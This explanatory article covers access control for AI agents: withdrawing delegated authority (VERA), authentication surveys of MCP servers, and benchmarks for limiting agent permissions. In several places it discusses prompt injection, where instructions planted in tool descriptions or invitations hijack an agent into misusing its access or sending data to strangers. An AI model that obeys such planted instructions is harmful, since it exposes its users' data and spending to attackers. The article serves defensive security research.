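The design lets only the user who registered an agent deactivate it, so the expense agent Dana set up would stay registered after she left the company. Her colleagues could block it from contacting their own agents, but the company would need an extra rule to shut it down.

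### Withdrawing authority from a shared agent

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation should also end all delegations further down the chain. This is straightforward when each agent gets its authority from only one other, but agents can share helpers. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should then lose their authority. Suppose Alice's company has an expense agent for staff trips and an events agent for conferences. Both delegate to the same booking agent, which delegates to a payment agent:

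```
               company
              /       \
   expense agent     events agent
              \       /
            booking agent
                  |
            payment agent
```

The company now withdraws the expense agent's delegation to the booking agent. If its software disables every agent below that link, the booking and payment agents stop working, and the events team can't book anything. VERA instead lets an agent keep its authority as long as at least one path of valid delegations still runs from the company to that agent.

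Let *G* be the whole network and reach(*G*) the agents that some path from the company reaches. If the company withdraws a link *e*, the agents that lose their authority are

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

meaning those that were reachable before and are not reachable afterwards.

| Link that the company withdraws | Agents still reachable | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| Expense agent → booking agent | All four | None |
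| Events agent → booking agent | All four | None |
| Both of these at once | Expense and events agents | Booking and payment agents |
| Company → expense agent | Events, booking and payment agents | Expense agent |

When the company withdraws several links at once, it has to calculate their combined effect. Withdrawing either link to the booking agent alone cuts off no agents, so software that adds up the two separate results would leave both the booking and payment agents running. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the cases they sampled from random networks.

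The rule assumes that the two grants cover the same permission. If the expense agent's grant covered Alice's trip and the events agent's grant covered only conferences, withdrawing the expense agent's grant should end the booking agent's right to book for Alice, even though it keeps working for the events team. The rule also fails where an action needs two approvals, such as from Alice's manager and finance, because withdrawing either one should stop the agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need different rules.

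The researchers tested VERA on 500 recorded runs of agents built with LangGraph, a popular framework. The runs covered only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times. In 13 of the 25, some agent received authority from more than one other agent. The researchers then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of authority and compared three methods.

| Method | Cut off exactly the right agents |
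|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% |
| Disable everything below the withdrawn link | 35.7% |
| Disable everything below it, but only within one organization | 49.0% |

VERA's perfect score follows from the test's design, since the rule also defined which agents were the right ones. The test does show that the software applies the rule correctly, and how far the other two methods depart from it. The third method missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected another organization's agent.

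An outside service can check the result from signed records, without asking a central server. The check took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents, and a service needs to run it only when a notice of withdrawal arrives, not at every request. VERA does not deliver these notices, so an agent that has lost its authority can keep acting until the service receives one.

### Do live servers check who is calling?

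Prototypes don't show what operators do in practice. Several researchers have surveyed how MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, handle logins. The largest scan, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found 7,973 live servers through two search engines for internet-connected systems. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) drew on eleven sources and tested 414 servers in July 2026. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) took a smaller sample from two public directories. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study for the security vendor Astrix, used an AI model to read the documentation of 5,205 code repositories and did not contact any servers.

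| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 41% had no login, 29% used fixed keys or tokens, 30% used OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 92% did not use OAuth |
| Sohail | 76 live servers | 83% required a login |
| Skverer | 5,205 documentation files | 53% used fixed keys or tokens, 8.5% used OAuth |

Padilla's 92% includes servers that use fixed keys as well as those with no login. The comparable figure from the largest scan is 70%, the sum of its first two groups. The remaining gap may come from how the researchers chose their servers, since a server that lets anyone in is easier to test.

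Skverer's figures are the most widely repeated and the least direct. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, and the model could not determine the type of credential for 26% of servers. A project's documentation also doesn't show how companies that use the software have configured it. Astrix released the results together with a tool for storing such keys more safely.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers that had no login and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a customer database, meant for internal use, that let anyone query more than 5,000 records. The share of servers without a login is therefore a poor measure of how much data is exposed.

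Sohail's high figure depends on where the servers run. On Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, 53 of 56 reachable servers required a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Smithery adds the login itself, so developers don't have to build one. This fits NIST's view that people adopt a secure option when it is also easy, although developers who care about security may be more likely to choose such a platform.

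The login also hinders defenders, because a security scanner without an account can't read a server's tool descriptions, where a malicious operator might plant instructions. Sohail could check only the seven open servers, and the scanner found nothing wrong with them.

A server can support OAuth but implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common category of flaw affected 97% of the servers and concerned dynamic client registration, the older way for agents to register themselves, which MCP has since deprecated. The researchers had selected servers that offered it, so the percentage does not apply to OAuth servers in general. Servers that still offer it keep the flaws until their operators fix them.

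Fixed keys remain in use partly because some of the services behind these servers offer no other way to authenticate, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out. An operator can put OAuth in front of its own server and still need a permanent key for the service behind it.

All of these counts cover public software, but Alice's expense agent would mostly use servers inside her company. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes companies where some internal servers have no login, others use one shared key, and a few have full OAuth. These companies have no single place to cut off access when someone leaves. The paper gives no counts, and scans from the public internet can't supply them. The scans also don't cover agent platforms that use other protocols.

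### Testing narrow permissions

A test of narrow permissions has to measure both how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes, because an expense agent with no permissions would resist every planted invitation but couldn't book a trip. AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through planted text, measures the two separately. Zhou and Zhang (not the team that scanned the servers) recommend it as a starting point for testing access control. They also mention ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose a tool with wide access when one with less access would be enough.

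Researchers have proposed many controls to test. Kim and colleagues found 60 methods of defending agents in papers up to October 2025. Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey compares access controls by what they restrict and what they depend on. It includes no figures for attack success or task completion, so it can't show which control works best. Its main result is that every group of controls depends on something outside itself.

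| Group | Example | What it depends on | How it could fail on the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | Conseca derives rules from material that someone has marked as trusted | The right choice of trusted material | Someone marks the outsider's invitation as trusted |
| Identity and delegation | SAGA and VERA | Trusted issuers, and services that read a grant the same way | A hotel thinks "travel" includes car hire |
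| Checking actions | Progent checks each tool call against rules | Accurate knowledge of what each tool does | A calendar tool also sends Alice's dates to an outside service |
| Tracking information | CaMeL records where each piece of data came from | Correct records of the source | The software records the invitation as Alice's own text |

Errors can also arise between controls that each work correctly. Suppose Alice lets the agent send her itinerary only to the client, but the company's software turns this into a general permission to send mail. If the agent then addresses the itinerary to a stranger, the mail server will accept the agent's credential and deliver the message. A test of the mail server alone would not find this error.

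A similar problem arises when several agents share a limit. If Alice wants one ticket and the expense agent asks two booking agents to find one, each can stay within its own limit of one ticket, and she ends up with two. A single agent can also buy two if the airline's confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again. To prevent both, a shared record has to reserve the purchase before any agent buys, and the airline has to recognize a repeated request. Recognizing a repeat is harder if the agent chooses a different flight on its second attempt, because the request then looks like a new order.

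If the agent never uses its access to Alice's mail, a normal test run won't show that it had too much access. Benchmark designers also shouldn't assume there is one correct way to do the job. The agent might find a hotel by reading last year's mail or by searching a public website. Only the first plan requires permission to read the mail, so a test that fixes that plan in advance would treat the permission as necessary even though the agent could arrange the trip without it. Zhou and Zhang propose giving each task an explicit set of permissions, letting the agent choose its own route, and changing the permissions partway through. The benchmark would then count forbidden actions that went through, permitted actions that the system wrongly blocked, and requests for the user's approval.

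### Recommendations that rest on argument

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) presented a design for delegation before one of its authors became lead author of the OpenID Foundation's white paper. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standard for logging in with an existing account. It is meant to let a service that receives a request verify that the request comes from an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed.

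The credential can also describe what the agent is unable to do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The agent can only read text, so it ignores a video from a specialist, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credential showed that the agent could only read text, the portal could ask a person to watch the video.

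When Syros and colleagues reviewed this design and three related ones in 2025, nobody had implemented and evaluated any of them in a real system. A year later, Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format for verifiable delegation chains, so there was still little in everyday use to measure. The main argument for the design is that it reuses login standards that already work for people and ordinary programs.

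Hardware-bound keys for agents are at a similar stage. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that keeps an agent's keys in a secure chip, so that neither the model nor malware running under the same account can copy them. The software that runs the agent, not the model, determines which service a signature is for, so a planted instruction can't make the agent log in to an attacker's site with the airline's key. For risky actions, the user approves one specific request on her phone, and the approval works only for that request. Ganesan argues that the design would have helped in five real incidents but has not built a full version. The analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on the user's computer, and, like DPoP, the design does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own access.

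| Recommendation | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Check every caller's credentials and permissions | Experiment (SAGA) | Tests with attacks that the designers did not anticipate |
| Limit tokens by time and number of uses | Experiment (SAGA) | A measurement of how much damage the limits prevent after a theft |
| Withdraw authority along a delegation chain | Experiment (VERA) | Delivery of the notices, and tests in live systems |
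| Require logins on tool servers | Counts of adoption | Evidence that servers with a login suffer fewer break-ins |
| Give each agent a signed record of who delegated what | Design argument | An evaluation of the design by South and colleagues |
| Keep agents' keys in secure hardware | Design argument | A full implementation of Ganesan's design |
| Require a person's approval for risky actions | No test cited | The share of bad requests that people catch |
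| Find a new owner when an agent's owner leaves | No test cited | The share of such agents that companies find |

Companies could test the last two recommendations without new technology. To test human approval, Alice's employer could occasionally add an unreasonable purchase to the requests her agent sends her and record how often she refuses it. To test how it handles departures, the employer could set up a harmless agent under an employee's name, close that employee's account, and see how long it takes anyone to notice that the agent is still running.
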